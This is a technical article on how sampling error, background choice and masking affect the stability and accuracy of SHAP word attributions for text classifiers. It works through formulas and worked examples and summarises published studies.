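Mean squared error, the average squared difference between two sets of scores, can make an unstable explanation look stable. On Yelp it was 0.00 (to two decimals) between runs with 25 KernelSHAP samples, although the rankings were almost unrelated. Suppose the scores in a 100-token review sum to 0.9, so the average score is 0.009. If each run has a typical error of 0.03 per token, more than three times the average score, the mean squared difference between two runs is only 0.0018, which rounds to 0.00.

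Whether two words swap ranks depends on the gap between their exact values, Δ, relative to the standard deviation of each estimate, σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability that one run puts the two words in the wrong order is

$$P(\text{wrong order})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 24 per cent for a gap of one standard deviation, 8 per cent for two and 2 per cent for three. Long texts have many words with scores close to zero, so many of the gaps are tiny.

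Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use this idea to decide how much of a ranking to trust. They rerun an explanation 50 times, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and find the largest k for which the distributions of the top k features are all sufficiently separate. In simulations with scores confined to a fixed range, k fell as they added features, which suggests a second reason why long texts have unstable rankings. Their experiments on real data used four small tables rather than texts. On two of them, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run, so the separation was perfect. The method should also work on text, but 50 runs per text take a lot of computation with a transformer.

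Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found the same conflict between measures on tabular data, using a new background sample for each run. They counted two explanations as disagreeing if the difference exceeded the lowest level they got from a random model. Almost no pairs disagreed by the ordinary distance between score vectors, but on a dataset of borrowers, between 10 and 65 per cent disagreed by their top three features, depending on the classifier and the sampling method. For one neural network, even the top feature differed in 43 per cent of comparisons. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

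For text classifiers, reporting how often each word made the top five over several runs is therefore better than reporting one list. A word that makes the top five in nine runs out of ten is worth discussing, but one that does so in only three may be there by chance.

### Values that cannot be right

If the classifier's output is a probability, some errors are obvious from a single run. Every v(S) lies between 0 and 1, so adding a word changes the output by at most 1 in either direction:

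$$-1\le v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\le 1$$

The SHAP value is a weighted average of these changes, with positive weights that sum to 1. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers it averages, so

$$-1\le\phi_i\le 1$$

A score of 1.4 on the probability scale is therefore wrong for any model. This is also true when a background sample fills in the absent words, because an average of probabilities is between 0 and 1. The check must come before word-piece scores are added together, since two pieces of one word can each score 0.7 and total 1.4.

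Permutation sampling cannot produce estimates outside the bound, because it averages real changes in the output. KernelSHAP can, because its estimates are regression coefficients, and the regression doesn't limit each coefficient to the range. Staying within the bound is only weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, since a score of 0.3 can be as far from the true value as a score of 1.4.

Log-odds have no such limit, so the scale alone doesn't rule out any SHAP value. The range of the model's outputs on the sampled partial texts gives a rough limit instead. If those outputs all lie between −4 and +5, a SHAP value of 12 would require much more extreme outputs on partial texts the explainer did not try.

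### Why more samples can make errors larger

In Yang and colleagues' Yelp results, the mean squared difference between two KernelSHAP runs rose from 0.00 with 25 samples to 0.82 with 200, then fell to 0.03 with 2,000. The rise is odd because more samples should reduce the error, and the rankings did become steadily more stable.

A likely explanation is that some of the reviews have about 200 tokens, roughly as many as there are samples, though this is an inference and not a finding of the paper. With far fewer samples than tokens, many sets of KernelSHAP coefficients fit the data perfectly, and common least-squares software picks the set with the smallest values. With about as many samples as tokens, the software has almost no choice of coefficients, and they may have to be huge to fit every irregularity in the sample. With many more samples, the irregularities average out.

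Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses this effect. For m samples and d coefficients, noise in the data adds to the squared error in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{d-m}\ \text{ if } m<d,\qquad \frac{d}{m-d}\ \text{ if } m>d$$

For a review of 190 tokens, the factor is 0.15 with 25 samples, 19 with 200 and 0.10 with 2,000. Nakkiran's formulas assume normally distributed inputs, while KernelSHAP's inputs are words switched on or off, so these values are only a guide. But they rise and fall in the same way as the errors on Yelp.

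A second comparison in Yang and colleagues' paper fits this reading. On another selection of Yelp reviews, the mean squared difference between KernelSHAP with 200 samples and the permutation reference was only 0.058. If independent runs typically had a mean squared difference of 0.82 from each other, they would have to average at least 0.41 from any fixed reference. The 0.82 may therefore come from a minority of reviews with very large errors, as expected if the problem only affects texts of a certain length.

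In the same comparison, the runs at 25 samples differed from each other by less than 0.005 but from the reference by 0.043, so their close agreement is not evidence that they are accurate. They probably agreed because they all gave nearly every token a score close to zero. Averaging more such runs would not remove this error, since they all share it.

It is therefore safer to set the number of samples in proportion to the length of the text. With ten times as many samples as tokens, Nakkiran's factor is 0.11. Sakib and colleagues used 100 evaluations per text, which would be close to the worst case for a film review cut off at 128 tokens, the maximum length they give for their BERT model.

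### Large values that are correct

A large SHAP value can also describe the model accurately. A common cause is a saturated output, meaning a probability very close to 0 or 1, where a small change in probability is a large change in log-odds. A rise from 0.999 to 0.9999, for example, adds 2.3. Software can inflate the value further if it computes log-odds from a rounded probability, since a probability that rounds to 1 gives infinity. Computing log-odds from the classifier's raw class scores avoids the rounding problem.

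In word-count models, a rare word can have both a large weight and a large TF-IDF value. If its weight is 8, its TF-IDF value in a three-word tweet is 0.7 and its background average is 0.001, its SHAP value is 8 × 0.699, or about +5.6. This calculation is exact, but the weight may come from only a handful of training texts, and a retrained model may not reproduce it.

Large values can also cancel each other. If "New" and "York" almost always occur together, the training data determine the sum of their weights much more precisely than either weight alone. A logistic regression trained without a penalty on large weights could give them SHAP values of +4.0 and −3.8. The full name contributes only +0.2, so the two values are best interpreted together.

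Cancelling values can also be a sign of estimation error. KernelSHAP's scores have a fixed total, so its errors sum to zero, and an error of +3 on one word comes with errors totalling −3 across the others. Only reruns can distinguish the two cases, because a real pair of opposite values reappears each time and a false pair usually doesn't.

### Testing an outlier

A common outlier test, which flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, is useless for short texts. An outlier inflates the standard deviation, so among n values none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For ten words that limit is 2.85, so the test cannot flag any of them.

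The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are much less sensitive to a single extreme value. The MAD is the median distance of the values from their own median. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and a common rule flags values more than 3.5 of these units from the median:

$$\frac{|\phi_i-\text{median}|}{1.48\times\text{MAD}}>3.5$$

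Take "The film was a long, dull period piece, sadly", with these invented scores in log-odds for the positive class:

| Word | Score | Distance from median | Robust units |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| film | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| was | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| a | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| long | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| dull | −1.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| period | +4.8 | 4.8 | 16.2 |
| piece | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
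| sadly | −0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The median is 0.0 and the MAD is 0.2, so one robust unit is about 0.30. "Period" is 16 robust units from the median but only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean. The rule also flags "dull", which readers would expect to have a strong effect. Sentiment classifiers should give most words values near zero and a few words values far from it, so a flag is a reason to check a value rather than reject it.

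The rule fails if more than half of the scores are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This happens easily in long texts with KernelSHAP's default of ten selected features, and turning off the selection prevents it.

The first step with a flagged value is to check its unit and, for probabilities, the bound, and the next is to recalculate it with more samples. The nine-word example has only 510 partial texts, so KernelSHAP can evaluate them all and eliminate the sampling error. For longer texts, several runs with different seeds give a mean and a standard error. Averaging is reasonable as long as there are many more samples than words, because *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for Shapley values, cites evidence that KernelSHAP has no noticeable bias even with a modest number of samples.

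Two techniques reduce the computation this takes. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) pairs every sampled partial text with its complement, the text that contains exactly the missing words, which reduces the variance considerably. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) proposes ways to estimate the standard deviation of each score by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results already computed. A user can then get a margin of error without rerunning the whole explanation.

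There is also a quick check that needs only four model runs and no sampling. It averages the effect of adding the word to an empty text and the effect of adding it last:

$$\tilde\phi_i=\tfrac12\Bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)+v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\Bigr]$$

The average of the two effects is exact if no interaction involves more than two words, as is the estimate from one pair of opposite orders in permutation sampling. For "good" in "not good time", the effects are +2 and −1, and their average is the correct +0.5. With interactions among three or more words, the average is only approximate. Still, if KernelSHAP gives "period" +4.8 and both effects are close to zero, the large score is probably an error, or else it depends on a combination of several words.

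If the value passes these checks, it belongs in the explanation. Deleting or shrinking it would make the scores add up to the wrong total. When averaging a word's scores over many texts, one can report the median alongside the mean, so that a few extreme texts don't determine the result.

### Estimators that give the same answer every time

Another response to rerun noise is to remove the randomness from the estimator, as Kelodjou and colleagues propose for KernelSHAP. They sort the partial texts into layers. The first contains texts with one word present or one word missing, the second those with two present or two missing, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, ordinary KernelSHAP completes the first two layers (30 and 210 subsets) and draws the other 960 subsets at random from the remaining layers. Their version, ST-SHAP, also completes the third layer (910 subsets) and draws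 only the last 50 at random, all from the fourth. If the budget is just enough to complete a layer, ST-SHAP draws no subsets at random.

Kelodjou and colleagues tested this on eight tabular datasets, rerunning each of ten cases per dataset 20 times. With complete layers, every run selected the same features. The layers soon become too large for long texts. A 200-word text has 400 partial texts in the first layer and 39,800 in the second, which would take BERT about ten minutes at the speed Yang and colleagues recorded.

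Using the first layer alone takes little computation, and Kelodjou and colleagues recommend it as a separate method. They compared its scores with exact SHAP values using R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if the scores are no better than giving every feature the same value. R² was at least 0.98 for all three models of house prices. It averaged 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data and −0.07 for a support vector machine on measurements of beans, although the median for the latter was 0.51. In both of these cases, the rankings of the features agreed better than the sizes of their scores. ST-SHAP would give the same scores on every run, even where they are inaccurate.

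For example, suppose a model subtracts 3 from the log-odds if "waste", "of" and "time" are all present and ignores every other word. In a ten-word review containing the phrase, the exact SHAP values are −1 for each of the three words and 0 for the other seven. The first layer contains only texts with one word or nine, so two of the three words appear without the third only when the rest of the review is present. Estimating from this layer alone gives −1.35 for each of the three words and +0.15 for each of the other seven. These scores add up to the correct total and are the same in every run, but all ten are wrong.

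The partition explainer is also deterministic, because it always builds the same tree for the same text. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested it on three detectors, which judge whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Each of 305 documents, 50 to 150 words long, was explained five times. For the two detectors based on RoBERTa, SHAP's scores were identical in all five runs. Over all three detectors, SHAP's average agreement between runs was 0.695 and LIME's was 0.136, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. SHAP's average was below 1 because the third detector, DetectGPT, gives random outputs itself.

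Schoenegger and colleagues note that any deterministic method automatically gets a perfect score on this test, so they added others. One replaced a single token with new text from a language model, without changing the detector's verdict. On the RoBERTa detectors, agreement on the unchanged tokens was 0.90 and 0.81 for SHAP, compared with 0.48 and 0.44 for LIME. This is better evidence for SHAP, because determinism alone does not guarantee similar attributions for two different texts.

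They also mixed sentences by people with sentences by ChatGPT. If a detector calls the mixture machine-written, the highest-scored token should come from a machine-written sentence. With SHAP, it came from the right kind of sentence in 81 per cent of documents for one RoBERTa detector and 63 per cent for the other. With random scores, the figures were 64 and 48 per cent. A detector may reach its verdict for an odd reason, so a miss does not prove that the explanation is wrong. These results are still far below the perfect score for repeatability.

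Repeatable explanations also did not clearly help people predict the detectors' outputs. Thirty-six participants with a background in computer science made predictions before and after seeing explanations. With SHAP, their accuracy rose from 75.5 to 77.8 per cent, which could easily be chance. With LIME, it fell from 74.1 to 64.4 per cent, although participants rated LIME the most useful.

To reduce noise, Yang and colleagues train a second BERT model to predict the scores that permutation sampling would give. It takes less than 50 milliseconds per text and always returns the same scores for the same text. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the permutation reference on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI, far below what KernelSHAP achieved with 8,000 samples. The scores also depend on the random seed used in training. Two versions of the model trained on the same data with different seeds had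 a correlation of about 0.77.

### Classifiers built on large language models

Large language models (LLMs) need much more computation per run, so researchers often settle for few samples. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters for the probability of events such as bankruptcy, based on financial data written out in a prompt. They used permutation sampling with only four permutations. They count about 440 model runs for a loan application with 21 features, but the real number is probably nearly twice that, because SHAP's explainer also runs each order in reverse. Their main results are patterns over 250 cases per dataset, where sampling errors partly average out. A ranking of the features behind one applicant's result would be much less reliable.

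LLMs can add a second kind of noise. A classifier such as BERT has a fixed output for each text, but an LLM that writes its answer usually samples words from a probability distribution, so the same partial text can get two different values within one calculation. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that SHAP values then don't have to add up to the prediction minus the base value, even if the explainer tries every subset. The values normally add up to this difference because each intermediate output is added once and subtracted once, but the two no longer cancel if they come from separate runs.

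Storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it restores the correct sum. It also reduces the model runs needed for exact values with ten features from about 10,000 to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise but does not guarantee the correct sum. Where the LLM's class probabilities are available, using them avoids the random choice of words.

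*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) tries to avoid the large number of runs by training a network to produce word scores from the LLM's internal representation of the text. It reports more than 92 per cent agreement with LIME and SHAP on four classification tasks. That is a good result if the LIME and SHAP scores were accurate, but a network that imitates noisy scores can be no more accurate than those scores.

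*SPEX* (2025) and its successor, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025), look for the few combinations of words that matter instead of scoring each word separately. On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the model's outputs much better than word-by-word scores did. Butler reports that SPEX needs tens of thousands of model runs and that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. Both methods directly address the interactions that cause sampling error, but their results are not SHAP values and are harder to read than a sentence with each word coloured by its SHAP value.

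A simpler option is to compute SHAP values for larger units, such as sentences. *Shapley in Context* (2026), a study of LLM predictions on financial text, lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation and suggests grouping features hierarchically. A review with ten sentences has only 1,022 partial versions if each sentence is kept or removed whole, so computing exact values is feasible even when the review has too many words to do the same for each word. A user can then examine the words in the one or two sentences that matter most.

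## How does the background sample change the values?

A different draw of background texts gives different SHAP values, even if the explainer makes no calculation error. For a linear model on TF-IDF features, the size of this effect follows from the formula β(x − x̄). The background enters only through x̄, the word's average TF-IDF value in the sample. If σ is the standard deviation of that value across the corpus, an average over n randomly drawn texts has a standard error of σ/√n. Multiplying by the size of the weight gives the standard error of the SHAP value:

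$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_i)=\frac{|\beta_i|\,\sigma_i}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose "time" has a weight of 3, a TF-IDF value of 0.10 in the text, a corpus average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Measured against the whole corpus, its SHAP value is 3 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.24 in log-odds. A sample adds the following error:

| Background texts | Standard error | Share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.054 | 22% |
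| 100 | 0.012 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 2% |

These figures fit a corpus in which one text in five contains "time", always with a TF-IDF value of 0.10. About a third of five-text samples from such a corpus don't contain the word, which raises its SHAP value to 0.30. In about a fifth of samples, two texts contain it, which lowers the value to 0.18.

A word's weight scales its SHAP value and the error in that value equally, so the relative error depends only on the texts. The relative error is largest when the word is about as frequent in the text as in the corpus. In a long review where "time" has a TF-IDF value of 0.03, its SHAP value is +0.03, but about a quarter of five-text background samples would make it negative. Fewer than one in a hundred samples of 100 texts would do so.

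The choice of background sample matters less for rare words. SHAP's film-review example keeps every word that occurs in at least ten of its 20,000 training reviews. A word that occurs in only ten is missing from 95 per cent of random 100-text backgrounds, but this hardly matters because its average across the corpus is very close to zero anyway.

With a linear model, there is little reason to accept any of this error, because the formula needs only each word's average, which software can compute over the whole corpus in one pass.

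### An error that every sentence shares

Let μ be the word's corpus average. Subtracting the exact SHAP value from the one based on a sample leaves

$$\hat\phi_i-\phi_i=-\beta_i(\bar x_i-\mu_i)$$

The error doesn't depend on x, the word's value in the text, so it is the same in every sentence. If a five-text background contains "time" twice, the score of "time" is 0.06 too low in every tweet and every long review. Averaging the scores from 1,000 reviews explained with this background doesn't reduce the error, and the error doesn't change the standard deviation between sentences. A new seed for the explainer reveals the error only if it also changes the background.

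Words missing from the text have the same error, but their values are smaller. In a review without "time", the word's SHAP value is −3 × 0.02 = −0.06. With 100 background texts, the standard error is 0.012, a fifth of the value's size. With five texts, the error is almost as large as the value.

A vocabulary can contain thousands of words, most of them absent from any one review, so these small errors can add up. Their total equals the error in the base value with the sign reversed. The standard error of the base value is the standard deviation of the model's outputs over the corpus, divided by √n. If that standard deviation is 2 log-odds, a background of 100 texts gives a standard error of 0.2. Comparing the base value with the average output over the whole training set is a quick check, but the two can match closely even when the values for individual words are wrong, because the errors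 can cancel.

### How many background texts are enough?

Most published measurements of the effect of background size use tabular medical data. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 variables, such as age and heart rate. They drew 100 backgrounds at each of several sizes and used each one to explain 13,476 admissions. Raising the size from 100 to 1,000 patients cut the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the variable, with a median of 13. The linear formula predicts a factor of 10, so it is a reasonable guide even for this nonlinear model.

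They also ranked the variables by total absolute SHAP value and split each ranking into quarters. One score measures whether a quarter contained the same variables in two draws of the background sample, and the other measures whether neighbouring variables were in the same order. Both scores equal 1 when the two draws agree perfectly.

| Quarter of the ranking | Same variables, 100 patients | Same variables, 1,000 patients | Same order, 100 patients | Same order, 1,000 patients |
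|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Second | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Bottom | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in the middle. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a variable can leave the top quarter only by moving down, while one in the second quarter can leave in either direction. The least important variables may not be ranked as reliably in word-count models, where thousands of words have scores close to zero and small errors can reorder them.

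### The mix of classes

The proportion of each class in the background also affects the scores. Suppose a complaint detector gives "refund" a weight of 5, and the word's average TF-IDF value is 0.06 in complaints and 0.01 in other messages. If complaints make up a tenth of the background, the overall average is 0.015, and "refund" scores +0.43 in a message where its TF-IDF value is 0.10. If complaints make up half, the average is 0.035 and the score falls to +0.33. In a message without "refund", the word's score changes from −0.08 to −0.18.

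Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, recommend equal class sizes. They used the same intensive-care database, in which 8.8 per cent of patients died. They argue that an unbalanced background probably overestimates the SHAP values of patients in the smaller class, because the base value is so low. However, the larger values correctly describe how such a patient differs from a typical patient, who survives, so they are not overestimates.

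The better evidence is a set of 14 outlying points in plots of SHAP values, such as a patient whose age had an unexpected effect. With a balanced background, 11 of the 14 disappeared. This could not happen in a linear model, because a new background shifts all of a variable's SHAP values by the same amount. In a neural network, the shift can depend on the patient's other variables.

Two of the remaining three points disappeared when Liu and colleagues also explained fewer of the surviving patients. Leaving some patients out cannot change the SHAP values of the others, so those two points must either have dropped out of the plot or have stood out less because the points around them had changed.

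They also trained new models on only the highest-ranked variables. With three variables, balancing raised the AUC from 0.733 to 0.747. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. With nine or more variables, the AUCs differed by at most 0.007. This is weak support for balancing, because a variable can be useful to a new model even if the original model hardly relies on it.

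In *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2024), Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues report that SHAP values for diabetes records were more stable with larger and balanced backgrounds. They used each model's training data as its background, so the model and the background changed together. For one variable, they give a variance of 0.0028 with the most data and 0.0001 with the least, which contradicts their conclusion unless they listed the figures in reverse.

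Changing the background can change which feature scores highest, even without sampling error. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP Score in Explainable Machine Learning* (Cifuentes, Bertossi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three yes-or-no features, which could be the presence of three words. The classifier accepts a text if it contains at most one of them. In a text with none, the third word's absence scores 0.25 if three quarters of all texts contain that word, and 0.08 if only a quarter do. The other two words, each present in half of all texts, score 0.19 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. The third word goes from first place to last, although the text and the classifier are the same.

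Cifuentes and colleagues propose reporting the range of SHAP values over all plausible word frequencies. This range is easy to compute for a linear model. If the corpus average of "time" could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, the word's SHAP value in the first example ranges from 0.21 to 0.27. For decision trees, they prove that finding the exact range is NP-complete, so it may not be feasible with many features.

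### When a new background changes the top features

Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of changing the background sample with that of retraining the model. They used one random seed for training and another for drawing the background, and varied one at a time. They used four tables of data, one about income, one about diabetes and two about different groups of borrowers. They trained five kinds of model, from decision trees to FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. For each test case, they drew five backgrounds of 100 rows and compared all ten pairs of the resulting explanations.

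New background samples changed the explanations more than retraining did on the two larger tables, and usually less on the two smaller ones. Three of the tables have only 8 to 10 features, so KernelSHAP could evaluate every subset, and this variation must come mainly from the background. German Credit has 16 features, so its results also include error from sampling subsets.

Their threshold for disagreement was a chance level, calculated from randomly generated explanations. For the distance between two lists of scores, they divided a total of 0.4 at random among the features, with most of it going to the top third. For rankings, they randomly disturbed a shared order. With KernelSHAP and random backgrounds, the results for FT-Transformer were:

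| Dataset | Rows | Features | Disagreement by distance | Disagreement by top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 0% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 0% | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 0% | 49% |

The top-three test is stricter than the distance test. Hwang and colleagues measure disagreement between top-three lists as one minus the Jaccard index, a value that can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1. The chance level for German Credit was 0.298, so one changed feature was enough to count as disagreement. On Give Me Some Credit, their formula puts the chance level for distance at about 0.125. Explanations based on 100 random rows differed from those based on all the training data by only 0.006 to 0.010 on average. These differences could have been more than ten times larger without failing the distance test. The 0 per cent figures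 are therefore weak evidence of stability, but the changes in the top three are real.

How often the top feature changed depended on the dataset. The top feature stayed the same in 96 to 97 per cent of FT-Transformer's explanations on German Credit and Diabetes, but in only 70 per cent on Give Me Some Credit, where just 6.7 per cent of borrowers had serious payment difficulties. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features in that dataset have small, similar scores, so small errors can change their order.

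The same reasoning may explain why confident predictions can have unstable explanations. Predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1 generally had more stable explanations than those between 0.4 and 0.6. On Give Me Some Credit, however, the confident ones were sometimes less stable. One German Credit applicant had a predicted probability of 0.94 of being a bad risk, but the top three features differed in every pair of runs:

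| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings status | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account status | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 of 5 |
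| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 of 5 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

Hwang and colleagues also tried K-means, which groups similar rows, and used the centre of each group as a background row. The explanations hardly changed between runs, but they differed from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 per cent of the top-three lists differed from the full-data list, compared with 6 per cent for random backgrounds.

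The version of K-means they used could cause a similar problem with word counts, because it rounds each coordinate of a centre to the nearest value in the data. In the first example, "time" has a TF-IDF value of either 0 or 0.10. In any group where fewer than half of the texts contain the word, its average rounds to 0. If that is true of every group, "time" always scores 0.30 instead of 0.24, and rerunning the analysis would not reveal the error.

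A word-count classifier also takes a table as input, with one row per text and one column per word, so all these checks work for it. The percentages may differ for text, since text tables have far more columns and are mostly zeros. The closest comparison is a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, which Hwang and colleagues tested separately, with KernelSHAP keeping only ten features per explanation. The top three features differed in 78 to 84 per cent of comparisons and the leading feature in 34 to 38 per cent, though sampling of subsets also contributed to these differences.

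### Masking does the background's job in a transformer

In explanations of transformers, the replacement for hidden words usually takes the place of a background sample. There are four common choices:

| Replacement | What the model receives | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text | The remaining words change position and can form new phrases |
| Padding token | A filler in the word's place | Models normally ignore padding in training, so they may not have learned how to process it |
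| Mask token | BERT's placeholder for a hidden word | It is common in BERT's original training but normally absent when BERT learns to classify |
| Unknown-word token | The symbol for a word outside the vocabulary | It is rare in models that use word-pieces; in older models it often replaces names and may have a meaning of its own |

Whichever background is used, the explainer has to run the model on texts unlike those it was trained on. The Shapley formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of visible words, so about half of a SHAP value comes from comparisons in which at least half of the words are hidden.

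Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make the most thorough comparison for text in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on film-review sentences (SST-2) and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then chose 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random, hid the same tokens with each of five methods, and measured how much the accuracy fell. A larger fall suggests that the altered texts are less like normal input.

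The mask token and the attention mask did best. The attention mask is a list that marks which tokens a transformer should ignore, so a word hidden this way keeps its place but has no effect on the others. The better of the two had a maximum lead over the third-best method of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa on SST-2. Replacing a token's vector with zeros was up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token for BERT on the same data.

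Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model and combining the resulting predictions was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This is surprising, because the filled-in texts look the most natural. The new words may add their own sentiment, which would lower accuracy by changing the text's meaning, even if the model can process the new text well.

Hase and colleagues did not test padding or unknown-word tokens. They also measured accuracy, not SHAP values, so their results help in choosing a replacement but do not show how much a word's score would change. The attention mask is probably the best guide to padding, if the model is set to ignore padding.

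Zeroing a token's vector has another problem in classifiers that average the outputs for all tokens. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) found that a hidden token still contributed to this average, and solved this by applying the mask again just before the averaging.

Even a good replacement can make an explanation depend on chance. Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Hiding the only word leaves a mask token, which never occurs in the training data for this task. The model's output for that token, which is the base value, therefore depends largely on the starting weights and the training settings. If two retrained copies both output +3 for "good" but output −1 and +1 for the mask token, the SHAP value of "good" is +4 in the first copy and +2 in the second.

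Their remedy is to include masked texts in training. Each batch contains the normal texts and a copy of each with only 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens visible. This improved accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and removed almost all the differences between replacements, while accuracy on normal texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It is a good option for someone about to train a classifier, but retraining a classifier already in use produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the original.

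The size of that improvement is also a reason to doubt a claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). The paper replaces words in prompts with a mask token and says this avoids out-of-distribution artefacts, meaning effects of unnatural input. Hase and colleagues found such effects even in BERT, which was originally trained with mask tokens. Most large language models are trained to predict the next word, with even less exposure to mask tokens.

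### When masks push predictions towards one class

Masked texts can also shift a model's predictions systematically towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure this by comparing how often the model predicts each class for masked and for normal inputs:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here q is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p is the share of normal inputs that it assigns to c. The bias is zero when the shares are equal. If a sentiment model classifies 50 per cent of normal reviews as positive but 90 per cent of masked ones, the bias is 0.37.

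Such a bias can give a neutral word a score. Suppose each mask token adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the positive class. Revealing a word removes one mask, which lowers the output by 0.1 in addition to any effect of the word itself. "Time" then gets −0.1 even if the word itself has no effect on the output. In a 20-word review, the masks raise the base value by 2 and lower the word scores by a total of 2.

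Sridhar and colleagues correct the outputs without retraining the model. They multiply the class scores by a matrix W and add a constant b, choosing both so that predictions for masked inputs match those for the complete inputs as closely as possible. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of masked words. For SHAP values in log-odds, separate corrections are essential if the bias grows with the number of masks, as in the example, because a single constant would cancel whenever the Shapley formula subtracts one output from another. A correction of −0.1 per mask would remove the false score of "time".

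The text experiments used Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on medical exam questions with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". The correction did not reduce the model's accuracy on complete questions. The evidence that it also improves SHAP explanations comes from brain scans, so its benefit for word scores is still uncertain.

### Choosing and reporting a background

The choice should start from the comparison the user wants to make, because every background defines a different one. For the text in the first example, with a TF-IDF value of 0.10 for "time", three reasonable backgrounds give three different scores:

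| Comparison | Background | Average for "time" | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an empty text | One text with no words | 0 | +0.30 |
| With a typical review | Random sample of all reviews | 0.02 | +0.24 |
| With other reviews of time-travel films | Sample of those reviews | 0.12 | −0.06 |

All three values are correct. The last is negative because the text uses "time" less than other reviews of time-travel films do. A balanced background helps explain what separates two classes, and a random sample of real inputs helps explain why a text differs from the usual ones.

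For a nonlinear model on word counts, the user must next choose the size of the background sample. According to Yuan and colleagues, SHAP's documentation suggests 100 randomly drawn rows, a sensible starting point. The user can draw several backgrounds of that size, compare the top-k overlap between the resulting explanations, and double the size until the overlap is high enough for the purpose. Each comparison needs fresh draws. If a larger sample includes the smaller one, or two samples together exceed the size of the corpus, the explanations will agree partly because they share texts.

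Hwang and colleagues found that disagreement did not always fall at each step as the background grew, so low disagreement at one size is not enough reason to stop there. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background texts. Even with 100 background rows, explaining 9,000 borrowers once took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. If running enough texts for stable ranks would take too long, reporting the variation is better than hiding it with a single fixed background.

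A report should give the background sample's source, size, class mix and sampling method, along with the base value and the number of draws. The table for the German Credit applicant is a good example of how to report the values for each word discussed.

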